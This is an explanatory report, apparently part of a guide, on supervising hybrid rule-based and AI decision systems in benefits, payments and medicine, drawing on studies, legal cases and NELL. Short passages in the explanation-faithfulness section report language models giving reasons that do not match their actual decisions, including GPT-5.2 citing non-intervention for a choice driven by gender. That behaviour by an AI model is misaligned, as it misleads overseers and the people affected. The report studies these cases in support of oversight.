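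In one case, the county stopped a San Diego man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The system used a limit of $2,082 and found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the provision on gross income.

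They tested 50 cases in this way, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, once with the real outcome and once with the opposite one. The results by category add up to 98 correct answers out of 100, although the paper gives the accuracy as 0.977. Naming the right provision was harder, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If the right provision was always among those named, an F1 of 0.51 means about one in three named provisions was correct.

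The high accuracy is weak evidence of how well the solver would catch realistic errors, because an explanation that someone's income is too high obviously contradicts a decision that he is eligible. In the San Diego case, the solver could have found this contradiction without any statute, because the county's explanation, once translated, already includes the rule that excess income makes a person ineligible.

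The check would probably also pass Lena's original letter. She is ineligible because of her savings, so a refusal is consistent with the rules, whatever reason the letter gives. To catch the omission, the solver would have to search for an eligible applicant who also has an income of 1,620 euros. It would find one with a child and 5,000 euros in savings, which proves that the stated reason is not enough.

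The explanation in the San Diego case has a similar gap. According to the hearing record, the man did not dispute the amounts but said someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. Without the benefit, he would have been far below the limit, so he needed to see that it counted, but the explanation quoted in the paper does not mention this. The printed rule also omits exceptions in the hearing record, such as the one for households with an elderly or disabled member. These exceptions did not apply to him, but the rule as printed would wrongly exclude other people.

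Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge several other limits. They had to reconstruct the explanations from hearing decisions, they tested only cases that rest on a single provision, and no agency has used the system. The logic also cannot capture discretion, and a translation error can lead to a wrong verdict.

### Whether a language model's reasons match its behaviour

If a language model makes the decision itself, there is no trace to compare with its explanation, so researchers have to test its behaviour. One method is to plant a hint at the answer in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

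In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

The other 76.7% of concepts may still have played a part. If a patient has four signs of the same disease, a model may use all four and still give the same answer when any one of them is deleted. Changed answers are also ambiguous. In the paper's main example, the model changed its answer after one of three rewordings that kept every clinical detail, so some changes after deletions may be unrelated to the deleted concept. The paper does not report a comparison with deletions of uncited facts, which would have helped separate the effect of losing a concept from the effect of changing the text.

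This also weakens another of the paper's findings, that deletions changed wrong answers more often (39.8%) than right ones (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But wrong answers may just be less stable, so that any edit can change them. Deletions did change answers more often on questions that the models answered inconsistently even without deletions.

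Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

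(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right in 80% of cases without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that is unavailable to an outsider.

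However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men because swerving would kill four women, but its explanation was that it avoids active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues stress that their score is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

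The two studies are compatible because an explanation can be a reasonable guide to a model's general tendencies even if no single fact in it was necessary for the answer. But a refused applicant needs to know what decided their own case, and an explanation method's accuracy on average does not establish that.

A system can also give incomplete reasons for a correct decision. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on applying rules on policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline that a waiver excuses. The valid reason is that the policy does not cover the claim. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent reasons. A manual review found that the automatic labels behind this figure wrongly marked about a fifth of complete explanations as incomplete.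 If the labels were as unreliable for correct decisions, the true figure is closer to 30%. The best of 17 automatic evaluators had an AUC of 0.58 at telling complete explanations from incomplete ones, where 0.5 is chance.

It is unclear how far larger models will solve these problems. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and the rate at which the edits worked rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations also tended to improve with size in both families of open models they tested, but found no clear trend among commercial models. Buyers cannot rely on the developers' own tests to check explanations. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of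 whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can also be accurate and still fail to help its readers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion, and could then change their choice. When the two differed, participants without AI experience who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. Participants with AI experience switched less often and more selectively, in 51.1% of cases when the suggestion was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

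Other studies find that explanations raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with an explanation added. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make their answers more accurate than the prediction alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations increased confidence in a language model's answers without helping people recognise the wrong ones. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found explanations helpful but relied on wrong advice about as much as participants who saw no explanations. Planting errors and counting how many readers find is therefore a better test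 of an explanation than asking readers whether they like it.

Some explanations do help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered questions together with an AI system, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of mind by 12%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when the AI was wrong. Specific evidence plausibly helps because people can check it. Lena can compare a savings figure with her bank statement, but she can't easily check a fluent paragraph about her "overall financial situation".

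### Using a readable model from the start

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper, which Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla cite, that organisations should stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A separate, simpler explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation will be wrong about some cases, and the person affected cannot tell which. A short rule list or a regression with a few weights avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation it performs.

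Readable models can be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Logistic regression was less accurate in the pneumonia project, but a later version of RuleFit roughly matched random forests. Small readable models also cannot interpret a scanned payslip or a doctor's letter. Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed that readability does not guarantee that people notice errors.

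The argument for readable models is strong in benefit decisions, because written criteria already exist and the applicant needs the actual reason for the decision. A language model can still read the documents if someone checks the facts it extracts. The argument is weaker for choosing which payments to audit, because a person investigates each selected payment before anything happens to the supplier. A more accurate model with imperfect explanations may be the better choice there.

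### Storing an explanation for reuse

A city that refuses hundreds of applications because of applicants' savings can turn one tested letter into a template with blanks for each applicant's facts, instead of having a language model write every letter from scratch. It should store the template with the exact combination of rules that caused the refusals, the rules' version and source clauses, the test results, and who approved the text and when.

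Each time a program uses the template, it should check that exactly the same rules caused the new refusal. A template for savings alone would mislead an applicant whose income is also too high. The facts have to come from the new applicant's documents, and the limits from the rules in force on the relevant date. In the San Diego hearing record, the ordinary income limit of $1,354 applied only from October 2019 to September 2020, so a template with that number typed into it would have been out of date from October 2020. When a rule changes, the city should retest every template that uses it. If a language model fills in or rewords the text, a new version of the model is also a reason to retest.

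Giving stored explanations to a language model that decides new cases is riskier. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers a question using a given explanation. The model then edits the explanation to support a different answer, and the researchers check whether its answer to the same question changes. If it does, they count the original explanation as faithful. But the change also means that the model follows the explanation it receives, so a mistaken one could change its decision. An explanation that the city has approved for letters therefore needs a separate test before it goes into the prompt of a decision-making model.

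## Supervising decisions and maintaining the rules

Once a hybrid system handles cases every day, people have to check part of its output, correct its mistakes and keep its rules up to date. The organisation also has to find out whether its reviewers catch errors, because a log of approvals does not show whether they read the files.

### Who decides a case and who changes a rule

The city with the heating allowance could let the system approve applications that clearly meet all three rules, and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. A caseworker should also see cases with missing facts, cases where the rules and a model disagree, and a random sample of the automatic approvals.

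| Action | Who may take it | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Caseworker | Old value, new value and supporting document |
| Override the result in one case | Caseworker | Both results, the reason, and the versions of the rules and model |
| Change a rule | The rule's owner, with approval from a second person | Old and new text, source clause, test results and starting date |
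| Suspend a rule in an emergency | Duty manager | Time, reason and the cases affected |

Unlike an override, which changes one decision, a rule change affects every later case. If caseworkers override the same rule ten times in a month, the rule is probably wrong, so rule owners should regularly read the overrides grouped by rule.

Caseworkers who have the authority to override a result may still avoid doing so. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a program that recommends decisions on benefits. Officially, the caseworker has the final say. But a member of a civil society organisation pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time, and that anyone who departs from a recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check. The paper does not measure how much this discourages overrides, but it clearly gives caseworkers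 an incentive to agree. If a review takes six minutes and a justification another ten, disagreeing takes nearly three times as long as agreeing. The city could reduce the difference by asking for a one-sentence reason whether caseworkers agree or disagree, and by also checking a sample of agreements.

Language models should have less freedom to override other components. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent that investigated cases and could override a fraud classifier's result. Its reasons for overriding the classifier were coherent and inspired confidence, but they were not evidence of better judgment. An organisation should therefore judge such overrides by how often they are right.

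### Review capacity and planted errors

Suppose the system sends caseworkers 400 flagged cases a day, each with a recommendation, and a proper review takes six minutes. That is 40 hours of review a day. A caseworker can spend perhaps six hours a day on reviews, so the office needs seven people. If it has only five, they can review 300 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 100 a day. After 20 working days, 2,000 cases are waiting, and a new case waits almost seven working days for review.

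Raising the threshold for flags is more honest than telling the five reviewers to clear all 400 cases by spending four and a half minutes on each, because the log then shows which cases nobody reviewed, whereas hurried reviews look complete. The office also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. If the recommendation takes effect automatically, a staff shortage will leave some decisions unsupervised.

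Supervisors can plant errors to test how well reviewers catch wrong recommendations. A supervisor takes past cases with known answers, replaces the system's recommendation with a wrong one, and mixes the cases into the queue. A program removes them before any letter or payment goes out. Suppose the office plants eight a day for five days, adding 48 minutes of review a day, and the reviewers catch 28 of the 40. Their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 55% to 82%. If 20 of the 400 real recommendations are wrong each day, reviewers with this detection rate will miss about six of them, or about 1,300 in a year of 220 working days.

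The number of overrides is a much weaker measure. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether human oversight exists only on paper. But 14 overrides a day could mean that reviewers caught all 14 errors, 14 of 20, or 14 of 100. A rate near zero could come from careless reviewers or from a system that makes few errors.

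The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a misread bank statement or an overlooked exception. Reviewers may still do better on planted errors than on ordinary work, especially if the errors are frequent enough to keep reviewers alert. The office should also count how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

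### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias can make people act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the system failed to flag. Most of the recent experiments test only whether people act on wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

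| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The difference between the columns overstates the harm because it also includes the benefit of a correct suggestion. The researchers chose the error rate and deliberately built up readers' trust, so the figures do not predict how radiologists would perform with a real product.

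Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

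If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The drop may have been larger among doctors who read the recommendations, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse results than right advice, but it does not show how the doctors would have done on their own, because no group worked without AI.

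*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, avoids this problem because experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw AI advice. They could then revise their estimates. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts crossed this threshold to agree with the advice. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, so on this measure the advice did more harm than good.

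The paper reports automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because in many of the assessments the advice was right or agreed with the expert. The rate stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the pressure seemed to make the experts' final estimates less accurate. The paper reports only descriptive statistics for this comparison, so the effect is uncertain.

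People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9.0% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Only warning such reviewers against trusting the system could therefore make their decisions worse.

The effect also seems to depend on how much the participants care about the task. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while the four without the bias all used experts doing work that fitted their jobs. The few studies that found the bias among experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it. The two recent medical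 experiments are partial counterexamples, though the doctors in Pakistan worked on written cases rather than with patients.

Cues about reliability can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 doctors worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. Other models may also have spotted the planted errors more easily than they would a real error, which several models might share.

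### Correcting rules with exceptions

When a reviewer finds a wrong decision, someone has to correct the rule without breaking it for other cases. Compton and Jansen proposed ripple-down rules for this in 1988, after trouble maintaining an expert system for thyroid tests. The expert leaves the old rule unchanged and adds an exception to it, and the program stores the case that prompted the exception. *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) calls this stored case the cornerstone case.

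Suppose the payments company starts with a default and one rule. Payment A, the cornerstone case of Rule 1, was for 12,400 euros, went to a new supplier and had one approver.

```
Rule 0: release the payment
   EXCEPT Rule 1: IF amount > 10,000 AND one approver,
                  THEN hold                      [payment A]
```

The system then holds payment B, a tax bill of 14,000 euros with one approver. The company's policy does not require a second approval for tax bills, so an accountant marks the decision as wrong. The program shows her payments A and B side by side, and she has to choose a feature that distinguishes them. "One approver" will not do, because it is true of both. She chooses "the payee is the tax office", and the program adds a rule:

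```
Rule 0: release the payment
   EXCEPT Rule 1: IF amount > 10,000 AND one approver,
                  THEN hold                      [payment A]
      EXCEPT Rule 2: IF payee is the tax office,
                     THEN release                [payment B]
```

The program reruns payment A. Rule 1 applies, Rule 2 does not, and the payment stays on hold. Payment B now goes through. If a tax bill later arrives with an unfamiliar bank account, the accountant can add an exception to Rule 2 in the same way.

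The check protects only the stored cases. If the accountant had chosen "the amount exceeds 13,000 euros", payment A would have stayed on hold, but the company would have released every payment above that amount that had a single approver. The exception applies only to Rule 1. If another rule holds tax bills for a different reason, someone has to add a similar exception to that rule, so the same knowledge can end up in several places.

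#### Results in pathology laboratories

Most of the field experience comes from laboratories that add comments to blood test results. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a system called PEIRS ran at a Sydney hospital from 1991 to 1995. A doctor training in chemical pathology built about 2,000 rules, adding about 1,800 of them while the system was in use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS wrote comments for around 100 of them, which a pathologist checked. It went out of use because the hospital's new information system could not exchange cases with it.

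The company that grew out of PEIRS, Pacific Knowledge Systems, reports more than 800 knowledge bases in use, the largest with about 16,000 rules. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. That is at most 98 hours, or about two minutes a rule, which fits the reported median of a minute or two. Digital's XCON had about twice as many rules, and half of them needed changes every year.

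These figures come largely from the company, in which Compton owns a small stake. They measure how little effort experts need to add rules, not how often the resulting comments are right. The company reports that its customers issue over 80% of patient-specific reports without a person checking them, so a wrong rule could affect many reports before anyone corrects it.

In an IBM project that cleaned up Indian street addresses, ripple-down rules were about as accurate as the learned methods on addresses from the region that had supplied the training data, and much more accurate on addresses from all over India. This is probably because the experts' rules described what an address should look like, while the learned methods relied on regional patterns.

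When a policy changes, editing the rule is better than adding an exception. If the company raises its approval limit to 15,000 euros, it should edit Rule 1 and rerun every stored case below it. Payment A will then correctly go through, so the owner also has to update its stored answer. An accountant who dislikes a policy should not be able to add an exception to it. She can use her experience to correct the rules about suspicious payments, but only someone with authority over the purchasing policy can change who needs a second approval.

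### Testing, expiry dates and rollback

Rerunning the cornerstone cases is a small regression test, a test of whether a change has broken something that worked before. A larger one reruns last quarter's cases under the old and new rules and lists every case with a different result. If the city raises its savings limit from 8,000 to 10,000 euros, only refusals of people with savings between those amounts should change. If the result for someone with 3,000 euros also changes, the edit had a side effect.

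Rules that depend on annual limits or temporary policies should have an expiry date. The system should warn each rule's owner a few weeks before that date and, once it passes, send the affected cases to a person. Switching the rule off instead could be dangerous, because without Rule 1 the default would release every payment.

If a new rule turns out to be wrong, the team can restore the previous version, but this doesn't correct decisions already made. Suppose the city used a faulty rule for nine days and refused 60 applicants because of it. The city would have to find those applicants and decide their cases again, which it could do only if the log recorded the version of the rules used for each decision.

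An update to a learned model needs similar tests, even if no rule has changed. A new fraud model may rank payments better than the old one but generally give them lower scores. A rule that sends every payment scoring above 0.8 to a reviewer might then flag 250 payments a day instead of 400. The team should run both models on the same cases for a while, compare the results with known answers, and set the threshold again. It should also run a fixed set of test cases every week, since providers may change a model without announcing it, as Simpson and colleagues suspected.

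### Alerts that stop working unnoticed

A hospital's decision support rule can fail even when nobody has changed it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four examples from one large hospital.

One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It began to fail when someone changed the drug's internal code in another system, because the rule still looked for the old code. Alerts fell only gradually, since patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records. In the second example, an accidental edit stopped alerts about lead screening for children. The other two failures produced too many alerts. A software upgrade caused a flood of false ones, and a fault in an outside drug classification led the system to recommend drugs such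 as aspirin to patients already taking one.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed hospitals' chief medical information officers. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one such malfunction, and two thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small, and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. But they could report only malfunctions that someone had discovered, so the true rate may be higher.

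Users complain about many false alerts but rarely notice when an alert is missing. An ordinary regression test might also have missed the amiodarone failure, because its stored test patient would still have had the old drug code. A better test is to enter a new fictitious patient through the live system every day, using the current drug list, and check that the alert appears.

Counting how often each rule fires also helps. If a rule normally fires 30 times a week, a week without alerts almost certainly means there is a fault. If it fires three times a week on average, and the alerts are independent, the chance of a silent week is e⁻³, or about 5%. Among 100 such rules, about five would be silent in any week by chance, so the hospital should wait for a second silent week, since the chance of two in a row is only 0.25%. To catch a gradual decline, it should also compare each month's count with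 the count for the same month in earlier years.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

In both the Michigan and Australian cases, a program averaged people's income over a long period and treated that average as what they had earned in each shorter period within it.

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for administering unemployment insurance, in October 2013. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so a person who had worked for the first six weeks and then claimed benefits appeared to have hidden earnings. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without an employee reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed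 benefits, plus interest.

The state's later review covered about 62,800 fraud findings made between 2013 and 2015. MiDAS made roughly 40,200 of these alone, and about 85% of them were wrong. Employees were involved in the other 22,600, of which about 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the employees. Still, the 44% error rate shows that involving a person did not guarantee a proper review.

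The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman* that people could sue the state for damages if it had seized their money without due process. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which catalogues disputes over automated decisions, lists the case's outcome as $20 million.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. When people did not provide payslips or other details, the program divided the annual income by 26. Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 150 dollars, the program calculates an overpayment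 of 425 dollars a fortnight, or 5,525 dollars in total, although the person owes nothing.

Government officers used to check such discrepancies by hand, for example by asking employers. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. *Beyond Explanation* lists $2.4 billion for the case.

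Comparing a few hundred calculated debts with people's actual payslips would have revealed the averaging error in either program before the first letter went out. Regression tests would not have caught it, because the averaging worked as its designers intended. Both agencies also missed later signals. A caseworker who reviews 60 cases a day can report a recurring mistake, but an agency that treats silence as an admission receives few corrections from the people it harms.

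### What the law requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes special duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so a hybrid system for the heating allowance would probably count as high-risk. The Act does not list ordinary checks of supplier payments as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems functioned and spot risks. Organisations that use such a system must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for benefit decisions. People were still contesting Robodebt debts years later, so a city may need to keep its records much longer.

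Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can supervise it effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. The Act does not set a minimum time per case or a detection rate for planted errors, so an office with five reviewers for 400 cases a day would have to judge for itself whether its supervision is effective.

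These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

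These duties may not apply at all to programs with fixed logic. A recital to the Act excludes programs that only execute rules written entirely by people, and this exclusion would probably cover a calculation like Robodebt's. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the program counts as AI.

After the MiDAS scandal, Michigan's legislature amended the Employment Security Act to prevent the same mistake. The unemployment agency may not find intentional fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must first examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. This rule applies whether the computer uses a simple averaging formula or a learned model.

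## What happens when a system adds to its own knowledge unsupervised

With ripple-down rules, a person notices a wrong decision and adds the correction. Many systems can also store new knowledge themselves, including facts extracted from documents, conclusions drawn from those facts, and notes on how earlier cases went. They use these entries in later cases before anyone has checked them. RuleChef does this on a small scale when it learns rules from another model's unlabelled answers.

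### How one wrong entry spreads

Suppose the payments company has a language model read its correspondence with suppliers and save useful facts. The model misreads an email about contract negotiations and stores "supplier K has a framework contract". Clause 4 of the purchasing policy exempts suppliers with framework contracts from the second approval, so the rule engine releases K's invoices with one approver, and the system records each invoice as handled correctly. When a similar supplier appears, the language model retrieves these records as examples and recommends the same treatment. Later, an analyst retrains the fraud model on the past year's payments. K's invoices are labeled "sound" in the training data, so the model gives lower fraud scores to payments that resemble them.

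If an accountant then finds and deletes the entry about K, the examples and the retrained fraud model stay as they are. The entry may even have come to seem more reliable with use, because nobody complained about K's earlier payments. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which an agent builds reusable skills on an inaccurate summary and the skills' apparent success reinforces the error.

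A true entry can also do harm. Gong and colleagues warn that an agent may store a successful strategy without the conditions that made it safe. For example, releasing tax bills with a single approver may have worked for the company only because an accountant always compared the account number with the tax office's. If the system stores the strategy without that condition, it will also release a tax bill with a mistyped account number.

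All these errors arise in normal operation. People can also plant false entries, so an organisation needs security measures as well as the checks described below.

### How fast accuracy can fall

Suppose a conclusion needs two stored premises, each of which is right 95% of the time, and the inference itself is reliable 98% of the time. The conclusion is then right in 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 88%, of cases. If the system stores such conclusions and uses pairs of them as premises, the accuracy of each generation follows from the one before:

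new accuracy = 0.98 × (old accuracy)².

Conclusions in the second generation are right about 77% of the time, and those in the third about 58%. A third-generation conclusion depends on eight original entries and seven inferences, and all 15 have to be right.

In the model, errors are assumed to be independent, and a wrong premise always leads to a wrong conclusion. The second assumption matters a lot, and it doesn't always hold. For example, if the system stores an amount of 12,400 euros as 14,200, the approval rule still gives the right result. In the table's second row, conclusions from wrong premises are right half the time. In the third row, a wrong premise always leads to a wrong conclusion, but people check every generation and bring its accuracy up to 99% before the system uses it.

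| | Original entries | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 95% | 88% | 77% | 58% |
| Wrong premises do no harm half the time | 95% | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| People check each generation before reuse | 99% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Errors are often not independent. If two first-generation conclusions share a premise, a conclusion drawn from both depends on three original entries instead of four, and is right about 81% of the time instead of 77%. Average accuracy improves, but the errors cluster. One misread email can make every conclusion about supplier K wrong while leaving the entries about other suppliers unaffected.

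The model can also be too optimistic, because it keeps the reliability of inference at 98%, and a system that retrains on its own entries may get worse at inference as well. On the other hand, the model leaves out new evidence, and a system that compares its conclusions with fresh documents can correct some of its errors.

### NELL, a program that read the web for years

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, is a program from Carnegie Mellon University that began reading the web continuously in January 2010. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and scientists, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components then searched for more examples. One learned phrases such as "mayor of X",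 one mined lists and tables on web pages, one classified words by their form, and one learned rules.

Each component proposed candidate facts. Another program promoted a candidate to a "belief" if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or several components proposed it. The components then retrained on the larger set of beliefs and started the next round. People had to approve the learned rules, but nobody approved individual facts, and this first version never withdrew a belief.

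After 66 rounds, NELL had 242,453 beliefs, of which an estimated 74% were correct. Human judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run.

| Rounds | Beliefs added | Correct in the sample | Estimated number of wrong beliefs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Samples of 100 give only rough estimates, but a drop from 90% to 57% is far too large to be chance. Carlson and colleagues attribute it both to NELL finding the easiest facts first and to its mistakes leading to more mistakes. The figures do not show how much each contributed, so the drop does not measure compounding errors alone.

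The decline also varied widely by category. In samples of 25 beliefs per period, the judges found no errors among record labels and almost none among scientists. For card games, the share of correct beliefs fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, while the number of new entries rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. Spam from casino websites had entered the category, with entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list".

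#### Cookies

One of NELL's best-known errors began with a correct entry, "cookies" in the category of baked goods. Websites also mention cookies that "are enabled in" a browser, so the phrase component learned "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods and proposed "persistent cookies" for the category. The word-form component gave "persistent cookies" a high probability because it ends in "cookies". NELL then accepted it as a belief because two components supported it. But both components had relied on the same entry, so their agreement added very little evidence.

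Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL* reports that labeling Internet cookies as "baked goods" led to a series of mistakes in that category. For example, the NELL system had read about people deleting their Internet cookies, so when it read about people deleting their files, it inferred that files were probably baked goods too.

#### What human correction changed

In June 2010, the team began to review NELL's knowledge every few weeks. According to a team statement quoted by History of Information, reviewers spent about five minutes on each category and relation and labelled the most blatant errors, which NELL then used in training. Estimated precision was 71% before the reviews and about 87% in a July spot test.

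One such review of the original 178 categories and relations would take about 15 hours. That is a small effort for a gain of 16 percentage points, but the two percentages behind it may not be comparable. The 87% is an average over categories and relations, and if each counted equally, a small, accurate category would affect it as much as a huge, inaccurate one. No second copy of NELL ran without corrections, so we also cannot tell how much of the change the reviews caused.

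The longer record is encouraging. In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018) report that by July 2017 NELL had about 117 million beliefs but held only 3.81 million (about 3%) with high confidence. To measure its progress, they retrained NELL on its knowledge base from 12 dates up to November 2016 and checked about 11,000 of the retrained versions' predictions by hand. They scored each version by how well it ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. The score rose over the years but was still no higher than about 0.6 out of 1.

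People had supplied 85,088 corrections in NELL's first 802 rounds, an average of 2.4 a month for each category or relation. The team had also added new components and enabled NELL to withdraw beliefs, so the corrections were not the only reason for the improvement. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of knowledge bases, notes that people still occasionally corrected faulty patterns and statements.

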